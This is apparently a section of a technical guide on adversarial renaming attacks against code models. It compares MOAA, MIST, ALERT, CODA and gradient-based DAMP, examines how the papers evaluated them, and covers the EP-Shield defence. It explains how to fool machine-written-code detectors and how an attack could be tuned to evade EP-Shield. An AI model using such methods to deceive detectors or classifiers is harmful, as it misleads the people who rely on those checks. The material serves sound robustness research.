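This failure shows up as an average much worse than the typical candidate. Zhou and colleagues describe this in MOAA's results, where candidates that do little except lower the victim's confidence raise the averages for the other two scores. Reporting the median and the best value beside the mean makes the pattern easy to see. A limit on name distance would keep the worst candidates out, but someone has to choose it, and a limit that suits a short function may be too strict for a long one because the score is a sum over all the names.

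A run may also be too short. The budget grows with the number of identifiers, so MIST renames each one just under 80 times on average in a function of any size. That is enough to try every name on a list of 40 about twice, but the importance scores distribute the renamings very unevenly. In a function with six identifiers, one with a 2% chance of selection gets only about nine of the 465 renamings, so most of its candidate names are never tested on the victim model. An even smaller share of combinations is tested, because two identifiers with 40 names each have 1,600 possible pairs.

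If the lowest confidence is still falling in the final rounds, more rounds will probably help. Running the search for twice as long on a sample of programs tests this directly. When Deb and colleagues doubled the number of generations on five test problems, NSGA-II came very close to the true front on four of them.

If the model's confidence stopped falling long before the search ended, a different response is needed, because the search may have no edit that can lower it further. One of Deb and colleagues' problems had a very large number of local fronts, where a search can settle without reaching the true one. Mutations that made larger jumps produced much better results in the original 250 generations. For code, the equivalent is to generate more names with CodeT5, raise the chance of choosing neglected identifiers or allow another kind of rewrite.

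## What the NSGA-II attacks achieved in experiments

In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, Zhou and colleagues tested MOAA against CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 on ten datasets. These covered five tasks, including translation between Java and C# in both directions and summarization in five languages. They compared MOAA with MHM, full ALERT, and ALERT's greedy pass alone. MOAA had the highest success rate in 28 of the 30 model-dataset pairs, and ALERT had the highest in the other two.

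MOAA's lead over ALERT ranges from one point to nearly 40, though. Some of the other figures are also harder to compare than they look, because MOAA returns a set of examples while the other attacks return one each.

### Success rates and queries

The table gives the success rates on the three classification tasks, with the average number of queries per success in brackets.

| Task | Victim | MHM | Greedy pass | ALERT | MOAA |
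|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | CodeBERT | 35.0% (1,054) | 50.3% (229) | 51.6% (644) | 52.6% (648) |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 52.2% (1,546) | 66.4% (213) | 70.5% (601) | 92.7% (145) |
| | CodeT5 | 58.7% (1,201) | 59.1% (269) | 63.0% (468) | 75.5% (111) |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 9.5% (268) | 24.8% (343) | 28.9% (2,157) | 27.5% (887) |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 4.8% (576) | 5.9% (358) | 7.8% (1,128) | 25.5% (1,464) |
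| | CodeT5 | 13.3% (225) | 15.0% (610) | 21.5% (873) | 20.6% (590) |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 33.1% (1,998) | 33.5% (469) | 41.7% (2,293) | 55.7% (380) |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 26.0% (1,011) | 30.6% (670) | 34.0% (721) | 73.5% (503) |
| | CodeT5 | 60.0% (948) | 77.1% (360) | 77.3% (383) | 93.5% (411) |

On defect detection, MOAA did best against GraphCodeBERT, where it beat ALERT by 22 points with about a quarter as many queries. Against CodeBERT it led by only one point, and Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the two attacks. The greedy pass came within 2.3 points of MOAA with about a third as many queries, so someone testing a CodeBERT defect detector would lose very little by using it instead.

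On clone detection, ALERT did slightly better than MOAA against CodeBERT and CodeT5, although only the CodeBERT difference was statistically significant. But ALERT needed 2.4 times as many queries as MOAA against CodeBERT and 1.5 times as many against CodeT5.

On each of the three tasks, MOAA had its largest lead when attacking GraphCodeBERT. Nothing obvious in MOAA's design explains this, since it treats all three victim models alike. The largest of these leads, 39.5 points on authorship attribution, is also the least reliable. ALERT did far better on this task in the original experiments by Yang and colleagues, and MOAA would lead that result by only 12 points. On defect and clone detection, Zhou and colleagues' re-run of ALERT always came within seven points of the original results, so there is no sign that they handicapped it in general.

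In the 21 comparisons on translation and summarization, MOAA beat ALERT by 4.6 to 17.0 points. But across all 30 comparisons, it needed fewer queries than ALERT in only 17 and fewer than the greedy pass in only eight.

### Where each attack stops

Zhou and colleagues count MOAA's queries only up to the first adversarial example, but calculate the average loss, name distance and modification rate from the examples in the final population of the same run.

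Against GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, MOAA found its first adversarial example after 145 queries on average. With the settings that MIST took from MOAA, a complete run on a function with six identifiers takes about 930 queries. MOAA's average loss of 0.215 therefore came from a search much longer than 145 queries.

The greedy pass stops at its first success, so with two labels its loss tends to end just under 0.5. On defect detection, average losses were between 0.40 and 0.45 for the competing attacks and between 0.22 and 0.35 for MOAA.

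It is less clear whether ALERT's genetic stage stops early. The pseudocode that Yang and colleagues published runs to the iteration limit and returns the fittest candidate, which should have a loss well below 0.5. The results suggest that the version Zhou and colleagues ran did stop early. Against GraphCodeBERT on defect detection, about 6% of ALERT's successes seem to have come from the genetic stage. If that stage had continued until the loss reached, say, 0.10, ALERT's average loss would have been about 0.407. The published average is 0.424, almost the same as the greedy pass's 0.426.

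MHM also seems to stop at its first success, since its average losses on defect detection are 0.40 to 0.44. Yang and colleagues limited it to 100 iterations in their own experiments, after finding that over 95% of its successes in a small sample came before that point.

MOAA may therefore have reached a lower loss on defect detection only because it kept searching. A greedy attack that continued after its first success could lower its average loss too. The same applies to summarization. For Go functions with CodeBERT as the victim, the rivals' average BLEU scores were between 6.4 and 7.1, while MOAA's was 0.09, but the rivals did not need to continue once the score had halved.

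On clone detection, stopping early barely weakens the competing attacks. Their average losses against CodeBERT were about 0.01, so the model went from a correct answer to near-certainty in the wrong one. MOAA's average was higher, at 0.06, perhaps because its population also contains examples with smaller edits that leave the model less confident in the wrong answer.

### Averaging over a front

Averaging an attack's results over a set of trade-offs can make it look worse than a rival, even when the set contains the rival's exact result. Candidates C, B and E, the three survivors in the worked NSGA-II example, illustrate this. All three fool the victim model, and lower values are better in every column.

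| | Confidence | Name distance | Share of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.20 |
| Mean of the three | 0.33 | 1.53 | 0.12 |
| Lowest value in each column | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Suppose a greedy attack finds C and stops, while the NSGA-II attack finds C and two alternatives. Although both attacks found C, the NSGA-II attack's mean name distance is three times the greedy attack's, and its mean share of changed tokens is more than twice as high.

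Zhou and colleagues use this to explain MOAA's unremarkable averages for name distance and modification rate. Against CodeBERT on clone detection, for example, MOAA's mean name distance was 3.27, compared with 1.52 for ALERT. For defect detection, they also plotted the median and minimum of each score over MOAA's population, and the minimum was better than every competing attack's average.

Reporting the minimum of each score, by contrast, can make the attack look better than it is. In the last row of the table, the three values come from two different candidates, so no single program has all three. And with up to 30 candidates to choose from, the best value will usually beat a single result from another attack, even if the search is no better. It would be fairer to pick one candidate from each population by a fixed rule, such as the successful candidate with the fewest changed tokens, and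 report all its scores.

The published averages also include only successes, so they cover different programs for each attack. Against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, MOAA averaged 1,464 queries with a 25.5% success rate, while the greedy pass averaged 358 with a 5.9% success rate. The programs on which only the more successful attack works are presumably harder, so including them may worsen its averages. Comparing the attacks only on programs where both succeed would avoid this.

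The best evidence that MOAA makes small edits comes from authorship attribution, where it changed a smaller share of tokens on average than ALERT despite both problems. Against CodeBERT, MOAA changed 5.0% of the tokens and ALERT changed 9.1%. Against GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5, MOAA's rate was less than half of ALERT's.

Zhou and colleagues do not make entirely clear whether failed candidates count towards the averages. Their formulas include only successful examples, but their commentary refers to the entire population. The formulas are probably right, because MOAA's average loss on clone detection against GraphCodeBERT is 0.08, but the plot of its candidates has a loss axis marked only from 0.6 to 1.0. An average that included those candidates could hardly be so low.

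It is unclear whether MOAA's success rate counts examples or programs. On authorship attribution against CodeBERT, the rates for MHM, the greedy pass and ALERT correspond to 177, 179 and 223 successes out of 535, which would fit five runs on 107 programs, but no whole number out of 535 gives MOAA's 55.6514%. Against GraphCodeBERT, the other attacks' rates all fit a total of 520, and again MOAA's does not. So MOAA's rate probably has a different denominator from the others, and its lead in percentage points isn't exact.

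### What the ablation says about NSGA-II

To find out which parts of MOAA matter, Zhou and colleagues compared it with three reduced versions on the classification tasks:

| Version | How it chooses the identifier | Where the new names come from |
|---|---|---|
| MOAA-v1 | At random | ALERT |
| MOAA-v2 | By importance score | ALERT |
| MOAA-v3 | At random | CodeT5 |
| MOAA | By importance score | CodeT5 |

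The full version beat the two that choose identifiers at random as well as MOAA-v2, so the importance scores help along with CodeT5's names.

The ablation is much weaker evidence about NSGA-II, because all four versions use it. A direct test would keep the importance scores and CodeT5's names but select survivors by the victim model's confidence alone. A second control could drop selection and try random combinations with the same number of queries. Without these tests, it is unclear whether a single-objective genetic algorithm with MOAA's names and importance scores would succeed just as often.

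The closest available comparison is between MOAA-v1 and ALERT, since both use ALERT's names. Zhou and colleagues show the ablation as bar charts without printed values, but the scale for authorship attribution starts at 50%. If no bar falls below that, even MOAA-v1 did better than ALERT, whose success rates were 41.7% against CodeBERT and 34.0% against GraphCodeBERT. This would favour NSGA-II, but only weakly if the two papers' success rates have different denominators.

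*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of the search method from that of the substitute names more cleanly. It gave seven search methods the same lists of substitutes and ran them on four tasks against the same three types of victim model. A genetic algorithm succeeded 49.28% of the time on average, compared with 45.14% for greedy search, but used about six times as many queries. It also did much worse in one case, defect detection with CodeBERT, where its success rate was 41.08% and greedy search's was 54.58%.

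Changing the names had a larger effect in one of their tests. A different list of substitutes raised ALERT's success rate from 60.47% to 70.21% against a CodeBERT model that classifies programs by the problem they solve. The new list was apparently longer, with up to 90 names per variable instead of 30, so the gain may not be due to better names alone. Wen and colleagues did not test NSGA-II, but their results make it plausible that much of MOAA's advantage comes from its names.

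For some victim models, the query counts also suggest that selection had hardly begun to take effect. Against CodeT5 on defect detection, MOAA needed an average of 111 queries to find its first adversarial example. At 30 queries a round, that is less than three rounds after the starting population. Against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection, it needed an average of 1,464 queries, or nearly 48 rounds after the starting population, and succeeded more than three times as often as ALERT. If NSGA-II's way of choosing survivors affects the success rate, the effect is most likely to show in this second case.

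### MIST against MOAA, ALERT and CODA

Yin and colleagues tested MIST on two detectors of machine-written code. GPTSniffer is a classifier built on CodeBERT, and CodeGPTSensor was the best published detector for the dataset they used. The dataset pairs human-written functions with functions generated by a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and it contains about 289,000 pairs in Python and 222,000 in Java.

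Yin and colleagues compared MIST with MOAA, ALERT and CODA, using the public code for all three. They gave ALERT, MOAA and MIST the same population size and number of rounds. CODA uses other programs as references to narrow its search. It first rewrites the target program's structure, then renames identifiers in the best result. Yin and colleagues also counted successes by program, which avoids the uncertainty about the denominator of MOAA's success rate.

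The table gives success rates, again with the average number of queries to the first success in brackets.

| Detector | Language | ALERT | CODA | MOAA | MIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | Java | 18.03% (241) | 30.58% (348) | **59.94%** (243) | 48.41% (97) |
| | Python | 6.57% (244) | 7.62% (348) | 51.95% (15) | **74.06%** (62) |
| CodeGPTSensor | Java | 20.62% (184) | 29.36% (348) | 49.62% (195) | **53.80%** (59) |
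| | Python | 6.22% (167) | 6.76% (342) | 53.55% (42) | **60.15%** (49) |

Both NSGA-II attacks did far better than ALERT and CODA. Because a different team ran this experiment, it helps confirm that MOAA can beat ALERT by a wide margin. Structural rewrites can't be the main reason for the gap, because CODA makes them and MOAA does not.

MIST beat MOAA in three of the four comparisons but lost by 11.5 points on GPTSniffer in Java. The two attacks use the same selection method, so the most likely causes are their different edits and different measures of edit size. Half of MIST's mutations are structural, so it makes about half as many renaming mutations in the same number of rounds. If GPTSniffer relies mainly on names in Java, MIST would waste much of its search there. Yin and colleagues report results only for an even split between the two kinds of mutation. A run with more renaming would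 test this explanation.

MOAA's average of 15 queries against GPTSniffer in Python is surprisingly low for a population of 30. If MOAA builds its starting population as MIST does, by mutating the original program, more than half of its successes must have come from that population, before any crossover or selection, because the average would be above 15 if half or more had taken over 30 queries. In that case, random edits to the original are often enough to fool this detector, and MOAA's high success rate against it is weak evidence of how well its search works.

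In another of Yin and colleagues' Java examples, renaming one loop variable from `j` to `n` changed CodeGPTSensor's label for the code to human-written, with 99.95% confidence.

CodeGPTSensor also failed differently in Java and Python, which the overall success rates don't show. Before the attack, it recognised 97.6% of machine-written Java functions, but only 6.5% on a test set that MIST had modified. In Python it still recognised 69.4% of machine-written functions, and most of its errors were human-written functions that it now attributed to a language model. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that it misclassified nearly all the human-written Python functions in the modified set, compared with only about 4% of those in Java. A university that used the detector on edited code would therefore miss most machine-written Java and wrongly accuse people who wrote their own Python.

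### Why the measures of edit size disagree

Besides name distance and edit distance, Yin and colleagues report the share of identifiers that each attack renames. They average all three over successful examples. These are the results for GPTSniffer in Python, where lower is better in every column:

| Attack | Identifiers renamed | Name distance | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 62.56% | 0.60 | **44.78** |
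| CODA | 85.80% | 1.62 | 70.49 |
| MOAA | **7.25%** | 0.53 | 281.19 |
| MIST | 7.42% | **0.46** | 139.11 |

MOAA makes the smallest edits by the first measure but by far the largest by the last. Against GPTSniffer, it renamed 36.08% of the identifiers in Java, five times the share in Python, but its edit distance was lower in Java, at 145 characters.

This may be partly because the attacks succeeded on different programs. ALERT fooled GPTSniffer on only 6.57% of the Python functions. If these were mostly short functions with few names, renaming two of three identifiers would change a high share of them but give a small edit distance. MOAA succeeded on many more functions, probably including long ones, where renaming one of 14 identifiers changes only 7% of them but may change the text in many places.

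That is unlikely to account for 281 characters, though. A total name distance of 0.53 suggests that MOAA typically changed just one or two names. If it changed one name that occurs five times, each occurrence would have to differ by about 56 characters, and names in code are normally much shorter than that. CodeT5 might sometimes produce such long names. The tool might also change spacing or remove comments when it writes the program back out, which would increase the edit distance but neither of the other measures. These changes could also affect the detector directly and help explain why MOAA needed so few queries. Comparing some of MOAA's outputs with the originals line by line would show where the extra characters come from.

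The choice of measure also affects how MIST compares with its rivals. Only the edit distance counts MIST's structural rewrites, and by that measure MIST made larger edits than ALERT in all four comparisons and than CODA in both Python comparisons.

MIST's edit distance was lower than MOAA's in every comparison, but MIST's search minimises this distance. MOAA's search minimises the share of changed tokens, which Yin and colleagues don't report. A ranking that combines several measures, such as the TOPSIS score they use to compare the attacks, therefore depends partly on which measures of edit size it includes.

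## Choosing among the results and checking that the code looks natural

An NSGA-II run returns a set of candidates, but most uses need only one. The candidates can differ a good deal. In *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*, the plot for one function from the defect data has axes running from 0.1 to 0.5 for the loss and from 15% to 30% for the share of changed tokens. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which candidate is best.

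### Four ways to pick one candidate

The three survivors of the worked NSGA-II example, C, B and E, all fool the victim model. From C to B to E, the model's confidence in the correct label falls (0.48, 0.30, 0.20), while the name distance (0.5, 1.5, 2.6) and the share of changed tokens (5%, 12%, 20%) rise.

The simplest rule is to take the successful candidate with the smallest edit, which is C. This choice is reproducible, but it favours candidates that only just succeed. The victim model's confidence in the correct label is still 48% for C, so a slightly retrained model might well classify it correctly. The user also has to choose one measure of edit size, since different measures can rank the same edits differently.

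A user can instead set a limit on each score. If the confidence may be at most 0.35, the name distance at most 2 and the share of changed tokens at most 15%, only B qualifies. If the confidence limit is lowered to 0.25, none of the results qualify, and the search has to continue or the user has to relax a limit. Limits suit objectives that only need to be good enough. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, which is not about code, makes the related argument that improving an objective beyond its goal is wasted effort.

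A third rule is to choose the knee, the point after which each further drop in confidence requires changing many more tokens. Going from C to B changes another 7% of the tokens and lowers the confidence by 18 points, or about 2.6 points for each 1% of tokens. Going from B to E changes another 8% but lowers it by only 10 points, or 1.25 for each 1%, so B is the knee. This rule needs no weights, but some fronts have no clear bend, and a third objective makes the knee harder to define.

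The fourth way is a weighted ranking. TOPSIS (technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution) compares each candidate with an imaginary ideal that has the best value in every column and an imaginary worst case that has the worst:

1. Divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column, which removes the units.
2. Multiply each result by the weight of its objective.
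3. Take the best value in each column as the ideal and the worst value as the worst case.
4. Calculate each candidate's straight-line distance to the ideal, d⁺, and to the worst case, d⁻.
5. Rank the candidates by closeness, d⁻ / (d⁺ + d⁻), where 1 is best.

Suppose the weights are 0.5 for confidence and 0.25 for each of the other two scores. The divisor for confidence is √(0.48² + 0.30² + 0.20²) = 0.600, so B's 0.30 becomes 0.500 after division and 0.250 after weighting. The same steps turn B's other two scores into 0.123 and 0.126. The ideal is (0.167, 0.041, 0.052) and the worst case is (0.400, 0.214, 0.210). B's distances from them are d⁺ = 0.138 and d⁻ = 0.194, so its closeness is 0.58.

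| Candidate | Equal weights | Weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Weights 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | **0.58** | 0.62 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.50 | **0.70** |

Each candidate ranks first under one set of weights. TOPSIS makes the user's preferences explicit, but the user still has to choose the weights and should do so before anyone sees the results.

The ranking also depends on which other candidates are in the set. If E's name distance were 20 instead of 2.6, then under equal weights B would score 0.75 and C 0.71. B would overtake C although neither had changed, and E would still come last. Applying limits first to remove extreme candidates makes such reversals less likely.

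A final step can shrink the edit, whichever rule is used to pick the candidate. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) found in *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples* that a minimisation step after the search further reduces the change to an adversarial image. For renamed code, the equivalent is to restore the original names one at a time, keeping each restoration if the attack still succeeds. This takes one query per renamed identifier.

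### Success against naturalness

How much less natural does a successful attack usually make the code? *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) compared five black-box attacks on vulnerability detection, clone detection and summarization. The attacks targeted CodeBERT, CodeGPT (a purely generative model) and PLBART (which has an encoder and a decoder, like CodeT5). The experiments covered over 150,000 target programs and 100 million queries.

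| Attack | Edits | Average success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random names, kept or rejected using the victim's confidence | 57.83% | 1,614 |
| WIR-Random | Random names, most important identifiers first | 38.77% | 213 |
| ACCENT | Names with similar vectors | 36.40% | 160 |
| ALERT | Names predicted from the context | 20.32% | 1,946 |
| StyleTransfer | Structural rewrites, log statements and dead code | 12.12% | 446 |

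Du and colleagues measured quality by the share of identifiers renamed, the share of tokens changed, the edit distance in characters, and the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for the old and new programs. MHM and WIR-Random, which succeeded most often, did worst on these measures. ACCENT had the best average for the share of tokens changed, and ALERT had the best averages on the other three. Du and colleagues concluded that there is a trade-off between success and naturalness. They suggest that random names work well because the resulting programs are unlike those the models learned from.

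The trade-off is not strict. ACCENT's success rate was only 2.4 points below WIR-Random's, yet its programs stayed more similar to the originals. BeamAttack, which Du and colleagues designed after the comparison, succeeded more often than ALERT and had similar quality scores.

The similarity score is also a weak measure of naturalness. It varies little, with averages for the three victim models all between 0.970 and 0.972. It is also partly circular, because ALERT uses CodeBERT's vectors to choose its names.

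ALERT did far worse here than in its own paper. It fooled CodeBERT's vulnerability detector on 4.23% of programs, compared with 53.62% in the original experiments, probably because the detectors were different. The detector here was 98.7% accurate on a Java test suite, while the original was only 64% accurate on C functions.

### Ratings by programmers

All four measures are formulas, but naturalness is a judgement about how code looks to people. Yang and colleagues argue that naturalness matters because people review code before accepting it. They cite a finding that 21.7% of patches to Eclipse and Mozilla projects failed review because of bad names or broken coding conventions.

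In a test of ALERT, four programmers rated altered versions of 100 C functions, each at most 200 tokens long. The raters saw the original beside each version, with the changed names highlighted, but did not know which attack had produced it. They scored their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5.

ALERT averaged 3.95 for naturalness. The paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in the introduction and 1.86 in the results, both far below ALERT's. A version of MHM that used ALERT's names scored only slightly below ALERT, so the naturalness seems to come mainly from the available names rather than the search.

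The sample favours easy cases because it includes only functions on which all three attacks succeeded. ALERT's greedy pass probably succeeded on most of those, so the ratings provide little evidence about the examples that its genetic stage finds, which may need more renames. The statement also combines two questions, since a rater might find `memory_map` a natural name but doubt that it means the same as `mr`.

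The appendix to *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* describes a larger study with ten raters, all with computer science degrees. It used 100 snippets of at most 200 tokens, again only those on which every attack succeeded. With one version from each of four attacks, this made 400 pairs, which the raters graded blind from 1 (incorrect, nonsensical or misleading names) to 5 (highly natural names that suit the context).

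Zhou and colleagues picked one member at random from each of MOAA's populations. This avoids choosing the most flattering example, but it hides how much the members differ. Suppose raters would give C, B and E scores of 5, 3 and 1. A random pick would score 3 on average, but a user who wants the smallest edit would choose C, which scores 5, and one who wants the strongest attack would choose E, which scores 1. With only one pick per program, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a poor population or an unlucky draw. Rating two members of each population, the smallest successful edit and the edit that most lowers the victim's confidence, would show the range and add only 100 pairs.

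Two other studies used similar methods. *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2023), which introduced CODA, had four programmers rate 450 pairs and found CODA's examples about as natural as ALERT's. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* collected separate ratings for naturalness and similarity, which avoids ALERT's double question. Its attack, Strike, scored near the top of the scale, but the sample had only ten programs per task.

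### A language model as the judge

Mu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate-and-Purify*, reached a much harsher conclusion. They had GPT-4 rate over 50,000 successful adversarial examples from 1 to 5, based on how well each new name fits its role in the program and whether an experienced programmer might have chosen it. The examples covered 36 scenarios, combining four attacks, three victim models and three tasks.

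| Attack | Overall average | Range over nine scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 1.80–2.62 |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 1.40–2.17 |
| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 1.07–1.29 |
| MHM | 1.16 | 1.03–1.28 |

The order agrees with the earlier studies, as both attacks that choose names from the context beat both that choose them at random. But the scores are very low. Depending on the scenario, between 70% and 96% of ALERT's examples got a 1 or a 2. (The paper states that no attack scores above 2, but seven of the 36 averages in its own table do.)

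The prompt gave GPT-4 the original program next to the altered one and labelled the second as adversarial. A real detector gets only one program, with no indication of whether anyone has altered it. These scores therefore don't justify Mu and colleagues' conclusion that over 80% of the examples from leading attacks such as ALERT are detectable.

They also trained a smaller judge that works without the original code, and tested it on unmodified programs. If it flags every program that scores 2 or less, it wrongly flags between 3.9% and 9.5% of unmodified programs, depending on the task. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted functions are adversarial, and the judge catches 92% of those and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. It would then flag 92 adversarial functions and 594 unmodified ones.

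Over 60% of the clean programs scored 4 or less, so a 4 from this judge is an ordinary score for clean code. Ratings of adversarial examples are hard to interpret without ratings of clean code for comparison.

### Why the ratings differ

The obvious explanation is that GPT-4 is stricter than people, but it doesn't fit the evidence well. Mu and colleagues also had six programmers rate examples. On ALERT's examples, the programmers and GPT-4 gave the same score 49% of the time and scores within one point of each other 90% of the time. Even if the programmers gave the higher score in every disagreement, and every gap of more than one point was the full four points, their average could be at most

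1.94 + 0.41 × 1 + 0.10 × 4 = 2.75

assuming that GPT-4's average was about the same on the examples they rated. That is still more than a point below the 3.95 that programmers gave ALERT in the original study.

Some of the evidence for this agreement is weak. The paper cites p-values below 0.05 from a Mann–Whitney test as evidence of consistency, but a low p-value on that test normally indicates a difference. The programmers were also meant to rate half of the 50,000 examples, which is over 4,000 each if they divided the work. They had instructions to ignore the length of "the answers", so they may have seen GPT-4's explanations, which would have pulled their scores towards its own.

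The examples probably explain much of the gap. Yang and colleagues used short C functions and a victim model with low confidence, which mild changes could often fool. Mu and colleagues used victim models with at least 96% accuracy on the two detection tasks, and did not limit programs to 200 tokens. A longer program usually has more names to change, and one strange name can lower the score of the whole program.

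ALERT's results across scenarios fit this explanation. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, it succeeded only 1.67% of the time, and its examples averaged 1.40. On summarization, it succeeded between 31% and 59% of the time, and its examples averaged between 2.04 and 2.17. When a victim model is hard to fool, the few examples that succeed may be those with the strangest names.

The edits may also differ. The original ALERT renames only local variables, but Mu and colleagues' paper includes examples with renamed methods too. In one, `copy` becomes `create` although the code still calls a related function whose name contains "copy". A misleading method name is easier to notice than a slightly odd local variable name.

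The ratings could also depend on what the raters compared and how the question was worded. Raters in the ALERT study saw ALERT's names alongside MHM's random ones, which may have made ALERT's names look better. GPT-4 rated one altered program at a time, under a prompt that called it adversarial. Separating these causes would require the same raters to answer the same question about both sets of examples, with some unaltered programs mixed in.

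For now, the high ratings are good evidence that ALERT's names look better than random ones in short functions, but only weak evidence that its examples would go unnoticed in general.

The programmers' scores also help in choosing search objectives. Mu and colleagues compared them with several automatic measures, averaging three correlation coefficients for each. In absolute value, the smaller judge had the highest average, at 0.68, followed by edit distance and cosine similarity at about 0.44, the share of changed tokens at 0.30, the share of renamed identifiers at 0.21 and CodeBLEU at 0.04. These figures slightly favour MIST's edit distance over MOAA's modification rate as a guide to what people notice, but they pool all four attacks, so they partly measure the easy distinction between random and context-based names.

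A language model can be too expensive to use throughout a search. Mu and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 on each of the roughly 2,000 queries in an ALERT attack would cost about $18 per example, at $0.03 per thousand tokens and 300 tokens per program. At the same rate, rating only the 30 candidates in a final NSGA-II population would cost about 27 cents.

### Repairing the names as a defence

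If unnatural names cause the wrong answer, replacing them may restore the right one. Mu and colleagues built a defence called EP-Shield on this idea by fine-tuning an open model with 7 billion parameters on GPT-4's ratings and repairs. EP-Shield looks for suspicious names, replaces them with more conventional ones and passes the repaired program to the victim model.

In one example, an attack renamed a Java method from `float4` to `f256` and a parameter from `d` to `j`. The victim model's summary then described the method as calculating "the F256 value of two bits". EP-Shield renamed the method `calculateFloat` and the parameters `byte1` through `byte4`. The new summary correctly described calculating a float from four bytes, so a repair can work without recovering the original names.

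The table shows how often each defence restored the correct output with CodeBERT as the victim, averaged over the four attacks.

| Task | Adversarial fine-tuning | Repair by GPT-4 | EP-Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 89.32% | 96.73% | 98.81% |
| Vulnerability detection | 92.22% | 98.23% | 95.93% |
| Summarization | 74.74% | 92.02% | 91.08% |

EP-Shield beat adversarial fine-tuning in eight of nine comparisons across the three victim models. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the victim on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The paper's headline improvement of about 83 points comes from clone detection with CodeGPT, where adversarial fine-tuning restored only 21% of answers. It restored at least 65% in every other comparison, so the training probably went wrong in that case.

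EP-Shield also worked against RNNS, a renaming attack that was not in its training data. It restored 87% to 99.5% of answers on vulnerability detection but only 69% to 77% on authorship attribution, perhaps because conventional names remove some of the author's style.

A harder test would let the attacker search against the victim model and EP-Shield together. Mu and colleagues suggest that attacks could use the judge's score as a constraint, and an NSGA-II attack could instead add it as a fourth objective. The search would then favour names the judge accepts, which are the ones EP-Shield is least likely to repair.

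### Accepting an example

Anyone who plans to report an adversarial example or train on it can check it in four steps:

1. Check the behaviour. Parse the rewritten program, compile it if possible and run the same tests on both versions. For a renaming, confirm that every occurrence changed and that the new name was not already in use.
2. Check the success. Send the saved text of both versions to the victim again, and confirm that only the original gets the right answer. For a translation or summary, read the output as well as its score.
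3. Check the names. Mix the program with untouched ones of similar length and ask at least two programmers, who have not seen the original, whether any name looks out of place. Reject the example if they pick it out more often than the untouched programs.
4. Check the size of the edit. Restore any original names that the attack doesn't need, measure what remains with a measure chosen before the search, and repeat the first two checks if the program has changed.

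## How evolutionary search compares with gradient-based attacks

ALERT, MOAA and MIST send programs to a victim model and use only its outputs to guide the search. An attacker with the model's weights can learn more from each program, because the gradient estimates how small changes to every part of the input would affect the output. Attacks that use gradients are white-box attacks, and the first ones on code models appeared before ALERT.

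### DAMP: a gradient step between names

Yefet and colleagues tested their attack, DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), on code2vec, which stores one vector for each variable name in a fixed vocabulary. Training uses the gradient to adjust a network's weights and lower its loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. DAMP keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead.

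It represents a variable's name as a one-hot vector v, which has a 1 in the position of the current name and a 0 for every other name. To get any wrong answer, it works as follows:

1. It computes v′ = v + η∇J(v, y), where J(v, y) is the loss for the correct label y and η is the size of the step.
2. The result has a number for each name in the vocabulary, so DAMP picks the name with the largest number.
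3. It renames the variable and runs the model on the new program.
4. If the answer is still right, it repeats the process from the new name.

To force one particular wrong label, DAMP subtracts the gradient of the loss for that label.

The gradient's entry for a name w is e_w · g, where e_w is the name's vector and g is the gradient at the vector the model currently receives. Suppose g is (0.2, 0.6), the current name has the vector (1, 0), and two alternatives have (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5). The entries are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so switching to the first alternative should raise the loss by about 0.5, and switching to the second should lower it by about 0.1. One gradient calculation gives such an estimate for every name in the vocabulary, whereas a genetic algorithm has to query the model for each name it assesses.

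Yefet and colleagues also attacked GGNN and GNN-FiLM, two networks that read C# code as a graph and choose which variable belongs in a blank. The table shows how often renaming a single variable produced a wrong answer. The baselines had the same number of trials.

| Victim | DAMP | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 94.00% | 65.90% (random names) |
| GGNN | 42.01% | 3.76% (random characters) |
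| GNN-FiLM | 16.45% | 4.44% (random characters) |

The gradient clearly helps, but code2vec is easy to attack if random names fool it two thirds of the time. DAMP followed the two best names at each of two steps, so it tried at most six names per variable.

Forcing a chosen label was harder. Across ten target labels for code2vec, DAMP's success rate ranged from 17% to 90%. A baseline that counted which names accompany which labels in the training data did better on four of them.

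### Choosing where to edit

DAMP searches for a new name but doesn't optimise the choice of variable. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, search for both together. One of their examples is a short Python function:

```python
def foo():
    b = 0
    r = b + 5
```

The attack can edit the function at five sites: the two variables, which it can rename, and three places where it can insert a `print` statement. Renaming `b` to `world` and adding `print("set")` at the third place changes the model's suggested name from `foo` to `delete`.

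In their notation, the rewritten program is

P′ = (1 − z) · P + z · u

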